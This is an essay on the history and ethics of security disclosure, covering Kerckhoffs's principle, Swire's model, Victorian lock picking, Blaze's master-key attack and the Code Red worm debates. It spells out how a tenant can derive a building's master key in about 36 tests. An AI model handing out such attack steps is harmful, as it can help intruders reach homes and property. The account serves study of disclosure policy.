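# Can Attack Techniques Be Kept Secret? Lessons from Security Disclosure

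## What secrecy and disclosure mean in security

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling other people about a weakness in a lock, program, network or other system meant to keep someone out. Whoever finds the weakness has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. If the finder tells the maker, the maker can repair it. Telling everyone warns users but also shows attackers how to get in. The finder can also tell no one, which works only as long as nobody else finds out. Locksmiths argued about this in the 1850s, and programmers have argued about it for decades. Companies that build AI models now face the same decision, both about tricks that get past a model's safeguards and about the software flaws that their models find. Much of the argument depends on how long an attack actually stays secret.

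### The life of one flaw

Suppose a company sells a program for reading documents, and two million people have installed it. A programmer makes a mistake in the code that opens files, and the next version ships with it. The program now has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. In this case, anyone can take over a user's computer by sending them a specially built document. Neither the company nor anyone else knows about the flaw yet.

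Two years later a researcher, call her Ana, notices that certain documents crash the program. After a week's work, she has a file that makes the program run a command she chooses. Her file is an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. It works by giving the program more data than the program has set aside room for. That general method is an attack technique. It is far older than this program, and attackers have used it against many products. The difference between an exploit and a technique matters for secrecy because the company can fix its own program in a few weeks, but no single company can fix every product the technique works against.

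Ana's flaw is also a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the maker has issued no fix, usually because the maker does not know about it. The paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* lists "private exploitation" as the stage right after discovery in a flaw's life. Ana is honest, but she cannot tell whether someone else found the same flaw earlier and has been using it to read people's files.

She writes to the company on 10 January. The company asks for time, and both sides agree to say nothing publicly before 10 April, an agreement called an embargo. Two other firms have built the same file-opening code into their own products, so they have to hear about the flaw too. They join the embargo, which brings the number of people who know to perhaps forty.

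On 10 April the company issues a patch, a change to a product that removes a vulnerability, and Ana publishes her account. Attackers can read it, but skilled ones hardly need it. They can work out what the company repaired by comparing the program before and after the patch, which engineers call patch diffing. The patch protects only those who install it. Suppose half the users do so in the first fortnight. A hospital that cannot easily restart its machines takes until the following winter, and it is in danger from the day the patch comes out until it installs it.

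### Three policies

Ana followed coordinated disclosure, formerly called responsible disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) give the usual reasons for both steps in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. The private report lets the maker prepare a fix before the flaw becomes widely known, and the later publication informs everyone the flaw affects.

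The policy makes sense if attackers do not already know about the flaw, the maker responds to reports and can write a patch in the time allowed, and users install patches when they are released. The assumption about attackers is the least certain, since nobody can see what they know, but some old evidence supports it. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the American law professor Peter Swire (2001) reported from interviews with network security experts that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed step-by-step scripts, and if a step failed, they quite possibly had no idea why. Swire took this as a reason to delay announcing a flaw until a patch was ready.

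Full disclosure means publishing all details of a flaw at once, whether or not a patch exists. Its supporters assume that capable attackers already know about the flaw or soon will, and that the maker will ignore a private report until customers get angry. They also assume that users can act on the warning, if only by switching the program off. The dispute over full disclosure goes back to the mailing lists of the 1990s, but the harm it does can be measured. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. This is serious evidence against full disclosure, but the comparison leaves out flaws that makers never shipped because they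 feared exposure, and supporters say such pressure on makers is a large part of the benefit.

Non-disclosure means keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. People do it to protect users who have no fix, to protect a reputation, or to go on using the flaw themselves. The holder is counting on nobody else finding the flaw and nobody who knows about it talking. The holder also assumes that the maker could not help, or does not want the maker's help, and assumes that users are better off ignorant or matter less than the secret's purpose. Secrecy is occasionally reasonable. Swire describes a defender who has patched every hole it knows how to patch and still has one left, so that publishing would teach attackers something and improve nothing. He notes that in some periods of the history of cryptography, the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent. Where a repair is possible,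 secrecy is hard to defend because, as Hall and colleagues argue, the vulnerability is the flaw itself, which stays in the product for others to find whether or not anyone has published an attack on it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have a much older rule about secrecy, which people sometimes quote as though it settled the question. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article on how an army should encipher its messages. It sets six requirements. The second is that the system must not need secrecy, and that its users must come to no harm if the enemy captures it. Kerckhoffs meant the secrecy of tables, code dictionaries and machines, and expressly excluded the key, the small changeable piece of information that sender and receiver share. He reasoned that an army has to give its code dictionary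 to many people, any of whom could lose it in battle, so the enemy could get it without a traitor's help. The third requirement is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like.

The modern version of Kerckhoffs' principle, as Petitcolas (2023) states it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas draws the wider lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Changing a stolen password takes a minute, whereas replacing a stolen design can take years. Hiding the design still helps a little. Hall and colleagues grant that an attacker who must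 first work out how a system functions has a harder job, but they object to relying on that.

This has broad support as a rule for designing systems, but Ana is dealing with a flaw in a system that has already been built. The company never meant its document reader to depend on a secret, but now that Ana has found the flaw, the reader's security depends on keeping it secret. In Kerckhoffs's terms this is a very bad secret to depend on, because the same knowledge can be used to attack all two million copies and the company cannot change it until the patch is ready. None of that helps Ana choose between publishing on 10 January and publishing on 10 April. Her choice depends on how soon a patch can come and on who would use the news in the meantime.

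Kerckhoffs argued separately for publishing weaknesses. His article exposes weaknesses in ciphers that French experts were recommending for war, and he wrote that he did not think this made him a bad citizen. One of his stories suggests why. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer had the text within a few hours. If a French officer could do that, a German one presumably could too, and would learn little from an article. French officers could learn a lot, since Kerckhoffs thought that only people who had studied codebreaking would stop making the mistakes that make good ciphers breakable. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, call the work a prime example of the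 importance of publishing research on attacks.

### How a secret about an attack ends

A secret about an attack can end in four ways: someone leaks it, someone else finds it, someone infers it, or its holder publishes it.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have to know. Swire imagines Microsoft trying to tell only authorised service staff how to repair a flaw in its mail program Outlook. At least thousands of people, and potentially millions, would need the instructions, and he doubts they would keep the nature of the flaw secret.

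Researchers call the independent discovery of the same flaw by a second person rediscovery, or a bug collision. It can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the first finder often has no sign of it.

Inference is easier to overlook. Patch diffing is one form of it. Another is working from a hint, such as an announcement that a certain part of a program has a serious flaw, which shows a skilled reader where to look. Using a secret can also give it away. In the First World War, British intelligence deciphered the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Publishing it would push the Americans towards war, but would also alert Germany that Britain was reading its codes. In Swire's account, the British went to great trouble to make the leak look as if it came from inside the Mexican government. The owner of a secret exploit has a similar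 problem, because somebody may be keeping records on any computer it breaks into.

Publication is the only one of the four endings that the holder of a secret can schedule. An embargo is an attempt to make publication happen before any of the other three.

### Swire's model

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), summarised by Harvard's Cybersecurity Wiki, is an attempt to determine when publishing does more good than harm. Swire, who wrote it, had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy. He began with two slogans, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships". Both are often wrong, he wrote when he announced the article on a mailing list in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004). His model starts from how much a disclosure helps attackers, by tipping them off to something they would have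 missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem. Combining the two gives four cases, here with an example of each.

| | Defenders learn little | Defenders learn much |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers learn little** | Public domain: a street map | Open source: program code that anyone may inspect |
| **Attackers learn much** | Military: the position of booby traps | Information sharing: a warning about a new attack that banks pass to one another |

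The open-source case favours publication and the military case favours secrecy. A newly found flaw such as Ana's usually starts out as a case of information sharing, where the news is valuable to both attackers and defenders. Under coordinated disclosure, the people who can write the repair hear first. The remaining defenders are the software maker's customers. Unlike an army, which knows its own soldiers and can order them to change a defence, the maker cannot reach its customers without also reaching attackers and cannot make them install the repair, so it eventually has to tell everybody.

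The model also considers how often people attack the same defence. Swire's stock example in his 2001 draft is a pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom, covered with leaves, on the path to a house. It works very well on the first trespasser. Testing for the pit may be fatal, so outsiders can't easily find out where it is, and a map marking it would let them avoid it without helping the owner. Secrecy is therefore the right policy for the pit, but it is brittle, since a trespasser who gets past will warn his friends. Swire's remedy is to keep filling in the pits and digging new ones at unpredictable spots, so that each attack becomes a first attack again. Changing a password or a cryptographic key has the same effect, which is one way to see why Kerckhoffs wanted keys that correspondents could change at will.

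Swire imagines a program that sells millions of copies and has twelve ways to break in, eleven of which the designer has rigged to freeze the program for good. An attacker with only one copy would be foolish to try. An attacker with many copies ruins eleven at worst, gets in with the twelfth, and posts the method online. Attackers can run these tests whether or not the designer publishes anything, so hiding the design gives very little protection. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarises Swire as also arguing that knowledge of flaws helps defenders by stimulating programmers to fix them. Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera a hundred times and learn nothing about it.

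Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, called Swire's physical analogies worthless in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004). He wrote that researchers attack a program by analysing it on a machine they control entirely, where they can always return it to an earlier state, and that breaking into somebody else's running computer is a different activity. He was right about that difference, and it strengthens Swire's case against hiding the design of mass-market software. Aitel made an exception for web applications, which run on the owner's machines, so researchers have to experiment there. These are somewhat closer to the pit in Swire's analogy, because the owner can watch the attempts and change the defence.

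The quantities in the model are also hard to measure well. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends blog, Adam Shostack argued that estimating how much attackers learn is harder than Swire allowed. He added that a defender who guesses too low will expect a break-in to take weeks when it will not, and will make bad decisions as a result. Attackers also trade information in an underground market whose quality outsiders can hardly judge. Swire agreed in a reply beneath the post that the estimate was often hard.

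People can test a program for as long as they like and still not find its flaws. Software developers told Swire that discovering a new one takes considerable hard work and expertise. Aitel replied that most people who did it for a living earned between a gas-station attendant's wages and a first-year lawyer's, so it was about that hard. Either way, finding a flaw takes some effort, which is why it can stay secret for a while. Hiding a particular flaw in a popular program may therefore be worthwhile for the weeks it takes to write a patch, though hiding the program's design hardly is.

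How many weeks a flaw can safely stay secret depends on how hard it is to find, and finding flaws has become easier. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, includes the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway. She writes that the leading AI models can now find exploitable flaws on their own at unprecedented speed and scale, and she calls for much faster repair. In Swire's terms, attackers then learn less from each publication, because they could soon have found the flaw themselves, and defenders gain less from it if they cannot install the patch in time.

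## Lock picking in 1851 and master keys in 2003

Ana's document reader is easier to repair than a door lock, because its maker can fix all two million copies remotely, while a lock maker has to send somebody to each door. Two disputes about locks, a century and a half apart, show how people argued about disclosure when repairs were slow and expensive. Each concerned an attack technique that worked against many makers' locks.

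### The Chubb and the Bramah

In 1851 the British public believed that nobody could pick the Chubb "detector" lock of 1818 or the Bramah lock of 1785. The detector was a catch that jammed when somebody lifted one of the lock's levers too high, so the owner would know of the attempt. Bramah's firm kept a padlock in its shop window in Piccadilly and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. According to *The spectacle of security*, by the historian David Churchill (2015), only one person had taken up the offer before 1851, and he had failed after a week.

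Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London in 1851 to represent an American lock maker at the Great Exhibition. *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (Hobbs and Dodd, 1853) prints the witnesses' letter and the arbitrators' report on the two locks he picked there. On 22 July Hobbs began work on a six-lever Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster. Eleven people certified that he opened it within 25 minutes and locked it again in seven. He had invited the Chubb firm, which sent nobody. Two days later he started on the Bramah padlock, in a room above Bramah's shop. Three arbitrators allowed him thirty days, and he opened it after 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. Bramah's firm paid the 200-guinea reward under protest. It complained that nobody had watched him work, and that he had screwed an apparatus to the wood around the lock, which a burglar could hardly do to an iron door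 without someone noticing.

Makers liked to judge a lock by the number of different keys it allowed. Hobbs had come to sell a bank lock with a key whose parts the owner could rearrange. If the key had ten parts, a thief trying one arrangement a minute would need about seven years to try them all. In the treatise's terms, trying every arrangement is the arithmetical way of attacking a lock, and Hobbs used the mechanical way. He kept a steady pressure on the bolt, which made one of the moving parts stick a little more than the others. He felt for that part, eased it to the point where it came free, and went on to the next one that stuck. This let him find the positions of the Bramah padlock's eighteen sliders one at a time instead of guessing all eighteen together.

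A lecturer named Ainger had already described the method in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* some twenty years earlier, in a story about a man who advertised that he would pick Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys. Within days or weeks, one of Bramah's employees had added false notches to the sliders, which misled pickers by letting the lock turn partway. Ainger declared the lock perfectly secure again. The trade seems to have believed him, and the published attack attracted little notice until an American used it in public.

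### Did thieves already know?

The affair alarmed people outside the trade. *The Times* worried that a taste for lock picking would spread among the wrong class of person, and *Fraser's Magazine* complained that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it".

The best-known reply is in the treatise of 1853. George Dodd wrote the book from Hobbs's materials, Hobbs corrected the sheets, and Charles Tomlinson edited it, though people usually quote the reply as Hobbs's own words. Hobbs and Dodd argued that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know far more than locksmiths could teach them. If a lock is weaker than its reputation, dishonest people will probably be the first to exploit this, so silence mainly keeps honest people ignorant. They compared a recent scandal over adulterated milk, in which timid people had objected that exposing the tricks would teach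 milkmen to cheat. The milkmen already knew the tricks, and only their customers had anything to learn. Hobbs and Dodd also expected open discussion of defects to lead people to invent better locks.

This argument is convincing about milk, but its factual premise looks doubtful for lock picking. Churchill finds that British experts had for decades regarded two older methods as the only practical ones, and there is little sign that burglars were ahead of them. George Price, a safe maker, made numerous enquiries in the 1850s and found no thief who had picked a good modern lock. If thieves did not already know the technique, Hobbs did teach them something.

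Thieves made little use of the picking methods Hobbs publicized. In the 1860s, Price reviewed 36 recent safe-breakings and found that two involved picking. The thieves who stole the South-Eastern Railway's bullion in 1855 got past Chubb locks with copied keys. The gang that robbed a jeweller in Cornhill in 1865 hammered metal wedges into the frame of the safe and wrenched the door open. So Hobbs's publicity did no harm that people at the time could trace, but this was mainly because thieves had easier ways in, which is not the reason the treatise gave.

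The benefits were mixed too. Inventors applied for many lock patents in the 1850s, though a new patent law encouraged them. Chubb brought out three improved locks and roughly doubled its sales in ten years. Hobbs and Dodd doubted that the new Chubb locks were any real advance, but Hobbs was promoting rival locks. Churchill also argues that the picking contests led makers to focus on the keyhole and neglect the safe around it, which the Cornhill gang attacked. Publishing an attack draws defenders' attention to it, whether or not criminals are using it.

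Even the treatise leaves out one attack. It describes a new lock by Edmund Denison, who had worked out how a very dexterous thief might copy the key if he occasionally got at the lock while it was open. Denison offered to explain the remedy privately to manufacturers. A footnote says of the thief's method that "it is not advisable to publish".

### One key, one lock and 36 tests

A hundred years later, the trade's attitude was closer to Denison's than to Hobbs's. In *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze compares the treatise with a standard 1953 manual on opening safes, which includes advice to destroy the book after mastering it. Blaze's interest came from his own work at AT&T Labs, where in 2002 he had considered how a codebreaker would approach the master-keyed locks in offices, schools and blocks of flats.

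In a building with a master key system, each tenant's key opens one door, and the caretaker's master key opens all of them. The usual lock contains a row of spring-loaded pins, each with a cut through it. A key lifts the pins, and the lock turns only if every pin has a cut level with the edge of the rotating part. To make the lock accept a master key as well, the locksmith gives the pins a second cut, which is level with that edge when the master key is inserted.

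A lock with six pins and seven possible depths at each position on the key allows 7^6, or 117,649, different keys. A tenant would need a very large supply of blank keys to try them all, and at one every ten seconds it would take nearly two weeks of nonstop work.

The weakness is that the pins work independently. Blaze (2002) explains in *Cryptology and Physical Security* that the lock also opens for any mixture of the two keys, with some positions at the tenant's depth and others at the master's. Suppose the tenant's key is 3-5-2-6-1-4. She makes a key that differs from it only in the first position and tries the six other depths there. The other five positions are already right, so if the lock turns at depth 6, the master key has a 6 in the first position. If it turns at none of the six, the master has the same depth there as her own key. She then repeats the process for each remaining position.

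Six positions with six tests each make at most 36 tests. This matches the paper's worst case, the number of pins multiplied by one less than the number of depths, because she can skip the depth on her own key. She can also stop at each position as soon as the lock turns, so if the master differs from her key everywhere and all depths are equally likely, she will need about 21 tests on average. At the top of the range that Blaze gives for such locks, with seven pins and ten depths, there are ten million possible keys, but she needs at most 63 tests.

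Cryptographers look for this weakness early, because an attacker who can test each part of a key separately only has to add up the number of options for each part, while the designer expected them to be multiplied. Hobbs had exploited a similar weakness in the sliders of the Bramah lock. The master-keyed lock follows Kerckhoffs's rule that only the key should need to be secret, but anyone with a key to one door can work out the key that opens all of them.

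Blaze tried the technique in real buildings, with their managers' permission, on locks from five manufacturers. It worked every time, generally within a few minutes, and the blanks cost less than about two dollars. The Associated Press reported in *Now everybody knows* (2003) that a 15-year-old boy made a master key in 15 minutes after Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised police forces, gave him the instructions, a file and some blanks.

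### What the trade knew

From the autumn of 2002, Blaze quietly circulated the details among lock makers, police and security specialists before publishing them. Then somebody leaked a draft onto the internet. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, a fact sheet for owners, Blaze (2003) wrote that he went public because the leak had made secrecy impossible and a general warning would now do more good than harm. AT&T sent an alert to police forces across the United States, and *The New York Times* ran the story on 23 January 2003.

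Locksmiths were not surprised by the technique. Lloyd Seliber, who taught master-key classes for the lock company Schlage, said he had been teaching it to his students. "This has been true for 150 years," he told John Schwartz (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed*. He estimated that about 20,000 people a year learned it in courses run by lock companies, the military and the police. In *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, Robert Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, recalled that he and others at a trade convention in Las Vegas had worked out their hotel's master key by a related method, using four or five keys from other floors.

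Many locksmiths were furious anyway. Blaze (2003) reports in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that most of the letters he received said both that everybody already knew this and that it was much too dangerous to publish. He dismissed the complaints because the two claims cancelled each other out.

That is a little unfair to the locksmiths. By "everybody" they presumably meant everybody in the trade, and a person can consistently believe that a technique is common knowledge among locksmiths and should stay there. But at 20,000 a year, and if few of them took the course twice, nearly 200,000 people would have learned the technique in a decade, and any of them could have passed it on. Several people also told Blaze that they had worked out part of it themselves to make a master key to their college dormitory, and he later found a message from 1987 that described a similar method. Yet the trade's own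 customers, the security managers who chose locks for buildings, did not know about it, Tobias told Schwartz.

This was the core of Blaze's reply. He had heard that the industry had known about the attack for more than half a century without warning the people who bought its locks. Some designs resisted the attack, such as the master-ring lock, in which the master key lines up with a separate ring around the rotating part, but they had sold badly, which he blamed on customers' ignorance. Some of the anger probably had little to do with danger. *The second sincerest form of flattery* (Blaze, 2005) describes a response at least as hostile to his later writing on safes, which concluded that they do their job rather well.

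### Locks that stay on the door

The locksmiths had a better argument than the one in their letters. According to social media posts Blaze wrote about two decades later, their case was that the flaw would be so troublesome and expensive to fix that everyone was better off if the trade kept quiet. He rejected this view but conceded that the policy "kind of worked" for about a hundred years.

Fixing the weakness was expensive. Giving every door a new key does not help, because an attacker can find the new master key with the same 36 tests, so an owner has to buy a different kind of lock or give up master keys altogether. Blaze's paper offers a cheaper defence, which is to put extra false cuts in the pins, much as Bramah's man had put false notches in the sliders. With one in each pin of a six-pin lock, the attacker is left with 64 candidate master keys instead of one. But the extra cuts use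 up combinations and make the lock somewhat easier to pick, and a locksmith still has to visit every door. Tobias expected most owners to do nothing because they had had no problems so far. Thieves could therefore use the technique the afternoon it was published, years before many owners would act on the warning.

However, the danger from publication is greatest at the start and shrinks as owners replace their locks or split a building into several smaller master-key systems, while the harm from silence keeps growing. As long as the trade says nothing, people fitting out new buildings keep installing the weak design, which makes the eventual repair bigger. When a flaw is expensive to fix, this is a strong reason to publish early, provided that buyers will pay for something better once they know about the flaw.

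The evidence on that is discouraging. Seliber said that harder-to-copy keys added only 1 or 2 percent to the cost of each door, but builders still turned them down, saying they weren't worried about ninjas. Systems with such keys made up just under a fifth of Schlage's lock sales. However, few of those builders probably knew that a tenant with a metal file could make the master key, and they might not have planned to live in the buildings themselves.

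It is hard to know whether burglaries followed the 2003 publication, because the technique leaves no marks on the lock and a break-in would look like the work of someone who had been given a key. Any harm done while the technique was secret would be just as hard to detect. When Blaze wrote that keeping it secret had more or less worked, a woman who had lived alone replied that she doubted it. She wrote that men with some skill or a locksmith friend had probably been terrorising former girlfriends and wives all along, and "we just never heard about it". Blaze answered that whenever he finds a friend has a master-keyed lock at home, he makes them replace it with one that isn't master-keyed.

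## Bugtraq, the Code Red worm and the 90-day rule

Until the early 1990s, most people who found a flaw in a computer system told only the manufacturer or a few trusted colleagues, as the locksmiths wanted Blaze to do. Software makers had less excuse than lock makers for leaving a flaw alone, but fixing it cost money, and they had no financial reason to do so while it stayed secret. Today's usual practice, a private report with a deadline for publication, came out of a long dispute over how to get makers to fix flaws.

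### From the Morris worm to Bugtraq

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a 99-line worm onto the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without help from users. Moore, Shannon and claffy recount in *Code-Red* that Morris's worm brought computers across the United States to a standstill, and that about six and a half hours passed before someone at Harvard posted a warning.

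Administrators had no agreed place to turn for help. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency funded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, later called CERT/CC, to provide it. Soon people who found security flaws were also reporting them to CERT/CC, which checked the reports, alerted the software makers and published the details once a fix was available.

Schneier (2001), in his monthly newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, blamed that last condition. Because CERT/CC would not publish a flaw before there was a fix, a maker could keep the flaw secret by not fixing it, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some makers threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and a few later took them to court.

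Meanwhile, security specialists shared details of flaws on closed mailing lists that admitted only people the organisers trusted. An archive of unrepaired flaws was among the most useful things an intruder could steal. Around 1990, Australian hackers stole one from a list called Zardoz, as Suelette Dreyfus recounted in *Underground* (1997). Some intruders then had details of flaws that were withheld from most administrators.

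Scott Chasin founded the mailing list Bugtraq in 1993 to end this. Anyone could join, and members could post every detail of a flaw, often with an exploit. *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999), by Jeremy Rauch, is the fullest early defence of the list. Rauch was hardly neutral, as he had helped found the company that hosted Bugtraq. He argued that supporters of the quiet approach assumed the honest finder was the first finder, when attackers had often held an exploit for months or years. He had also seen exploits surface between the private report and the patch, possibly because the report had leaked or someone else had found the same flaw. Rauch added that posters were always encouraged to tell the maker first, so full disclosure was milder in practice than the name suggests.

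He also argued that public discussion had taught programmers to avoid buffer overruns, which they used to know little about. In a buffer overrun, the kind of flaw that Ana's exploit used, a program takes in too much data. New exploits of this kind, he wrote, had slowed from ten a week to a trickle. Somebody had also published a recent flaw in IIS, Microsoft's program for running websites, together with an exploit while millions of machines were vulnerable. He was encouraged that attackers had hit relatively few of them.

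### Code Red

About eighteen months later there was another buffer overrun in IIS, and it went very differently.

A security company called eEye found the flaw. According to *Another Vulnerability Discovered in IIS* (Olavsrud, 2001), eEye told Microsoft immediately and helped develop the patch. On 18 June 2001 it published its advisory, *All versions of Microsoft Internet Information Services, Remote buffer overflow* (Maiffret, 2001). In it, eEye explained at length how it had got an exploit to work and promised to post a limited sample within days. The company had given Microsoft a more powerful version, which it said it would not release. It also said that customers of its own protective software were already safe.

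A patch already existed at that point, since the advisory gives the address from which to download it. Bekker (2001), in *IIS vulnerability compromises NT4 W2K systems*, also listed the patch on 19 June. Other accounts differ. Moore and colleagues date the patch to 26 June, and Lyman (2001), in *Full Disclosure*, a news report from that October, wrote that eEye had come under fire for publishing before Microsoft had a patch. But the most notorious case against full disclosure was a coordinated disclosure, in which eEye reported the flaw privately, worked with Microsoft on the repair and published when the patch was ready. People could fairly object only to the amount of detail.

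Attacks were predictable because the details needed to build an exploit were already public, as CERT/CC's *Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL* (2001) pointed out the day after eEye's advisory. A working attack script was in circulation by 21 June. The first version of the Code Red worm appeared on 12 July, 24 days after the patch, and spread slowly because of its author's mistake. Every infected machine tried the same list of addresses in the same order, so new copies kept retrying addresses that earlier copies had already tried. On 19 July somebody released a version that chose addresses at random. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak of over 2,000 a minute. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for the cost of Code Red and its successors.

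All those machines lacked a patch that Microsoft had issued a month earlier. The flaw had been kept secret until the patch was ready, but that could not protect machines that never installed it. Critics could still say that eEye had made the worm easier to write. Marc Maiffret denied it, telling Lyman, "It wasn't like we gave a blueprint", because attackers used the same tools as his company. His denial is hard to accept, since eEye's advisory had a section on how to make the exploit work. But a skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw by patch diffing, and nobody can say how much later the worm would have come without the advisory.

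A third worm, CodeRedII, attacked the same flaw on 4 August and left a back door in the machines it infected. The journalist Rob Buckley reported that Russ Cooper, moderator of a Windows security mailing list, blamed published details for making the worm more virulent. CAIDA, the research centre that tracked the outbreak, found that the new worm shared almost no code with its predecessors. Its author may still have learned from the published analyses, but by August anyone could see that the flaw could be exploited.

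Publication helped attackers quickly but hardly helped most defenders. Moore and colleagues found that Code Red mainly hit home and small-business users, who were unlikely to be reading Bugtraq. Even professionals struggled to keep up. Sean Hernan of CERT/CC expected 3,000 new flaws in 2001, and estimated that an administrator who spent 20 minutes reading about each would need half a working year. When Code Red started spreading again on 1 August, after two weeks of publicity, it still infected about 275,000 machines in a day.

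### The quarrel over "information anarchy"

That October, Scott Culp, the head of Microsoft's security response centre, argued against publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) listed five recent worms and observed that such instructions had been public for every flaw they used. The worms also used the published techniques, in some cases down to identical code and file names. Culp had no objection to announcing that a flaw existed, which products it affected and how to fix it. He argued that administrators need to install the patch but don't need to know how the exploit works, just as a person with a headache doesn't need to know how to cause one. Some of the patches had been out for a year when the worms arrived, which counts against the claim that publication frightens people into patching.

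The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming other people for its own mistakes. That was fair about the essay's tone, but Culp had conceded that makers should ship better products, and his evidence of copied code is a real argument against publishing exploits. He was less convincing about what would replace the pressure on makers. He warned that if openness led to attacks, makers would "have no choice but to find other ways to protect their customers", but he did not say what those ways were.

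Schneier replied in November with a framing of the dispute that both sides could use, a graph of the danger from one flaw over time. The danger is low while nobody knows of the flaw, rises as news of it spreads, and jumps when somebody writes a tool that unskilled people can run. It falls after the patch, but never to zero. The area under the curve, which he called the window of exposure, is what matters. Secrecy keeps the danger low but may let it last for years. People who publish a flaw raise the danger but hope to shorten it.

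Suppose a secret flaw leads to two break-ins a month and the maker takes three years to fix it, for a total of 72. If publication causes 40 break-ins in the month before a hurried patch and five a month for half a year afterwards, the total is 70. With slightly different numbers, secrecy would lead to fewer break-ins. The argument therefore depends on how much faster makers fix flaws under pressure and how many extra attacks publication causes.

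Schneier thought the pressure was indispensable. In a later essay, *Debating Full Disclosure*, he argued that break-ins hurt users much more than the company that sold the software, so the company treats a flaw as a public-relations problem and fixes it when the publicity gets bad enough. Researchers had tried gentler methods, but software makers ignored flaws reported privately and called flaws announced without details "theoretical". They acted only when researchers published complete details. Giving makers a head start worked, he argued, because they knew that publication would follow, and it would stop working if that threat went away. He also thought buyers had a right to know what they were buying.

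Weld Pond gave some evidence for this in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* He wrote that Microsoft and Lotus had recently taken only two weeks to fix the flaws he reported, while researchers who never intended to publish told him they got a very different response. This is the right comparison to make, although it relies on a few people's recollections, and the flaws he reported may have been more serious than theirs.

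Schneier's position had limits. He opposed publishing serious flaws in systems that were hard to fix, such as air traffic control. He wanted makers to have a few weeks' notice, and he thought it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to hand out easy-to-use exploits. Culp agreed with him on that last point.

Marcus Ranum, who had built one of the first commercial firewalls, thought publishing vulnerabilities was a mistake. He said so in a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in 2000, and again after a decade of disclosure in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (Ranum, 2007). There he asked readers to judge disclosure by its promise that publication would make software companies write better software. Microsoft, Oracle and others had since spent huge sums on security, but as far as he could see, people were still finding flaws at the same rate. He argued that disclosure had instead produced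 a grey market in which researchers sold new attacks to security companies or spyware makers, whichever bid higher.

Ranum thought the incentives explained this. The worse a flaw is for users, the more attention its finder gets, so the system gives the greatest rewards for the most harmful disclosures. His slides, *Script Kiddiez Suck*, cite Cooper's rough estimate that seven in ten security alerts were marketing. eEye's advisory, which also promoted eEye's products, fits that description fairly well. Ranum also saw no point in publishing details after a patch, when the maker and the users already know what they need to.

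The best addition to Ranum's case came from an InfoWorld columnist who used to support full disclosure. He argued that publishing a flaw greatly increases the scale of attacks. He guessed that perhaps a dozen people know of a flaw before publication, and they have to use it sparingly to avoid being noticed, but afterward everyone who wants it has it. Fewer than half of administrators patched within a month, and he could still see Code Red attacks coming from machines nobody had ever repaired.

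The weakest part of Ranum's argument is its comparison of the software of 2007 with what the enthusiasts had promised. The useful comparison is with the software that makers would have produced by then without the fear of publication, which nobody has seen. Weld Pond had already conceded that publication could not make developers learn from old mistakes, but he feared silence more. He thought it would stop the vandals but not the attackers who could find or buy their own flaws, and who could count on using them for months. Ranum was right, though, that the solution was for programs to install their own security fixes, which would almost eliminate the delay between a patch's release and its installation. He expected this to end the dispute within five years. Automatic updates did become normal, and they probably did more for the kind of people whose computers Code Red infected than any disclosure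 policy could have.

### Agreeing on a timetable

While the two camps argued in public, people in both were drafting similar rules. In 2000 a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, a short text that a finder could send along with a report. The finder was free to publish if the maker didn't answer within five working days, but was expected to be patient if the maker kept in touch. Even Ranum proposed something similar in his slides, with a neutral third party that would start a countdown of perhaps 25 days and keep a public record of which makers and finders behaved well.

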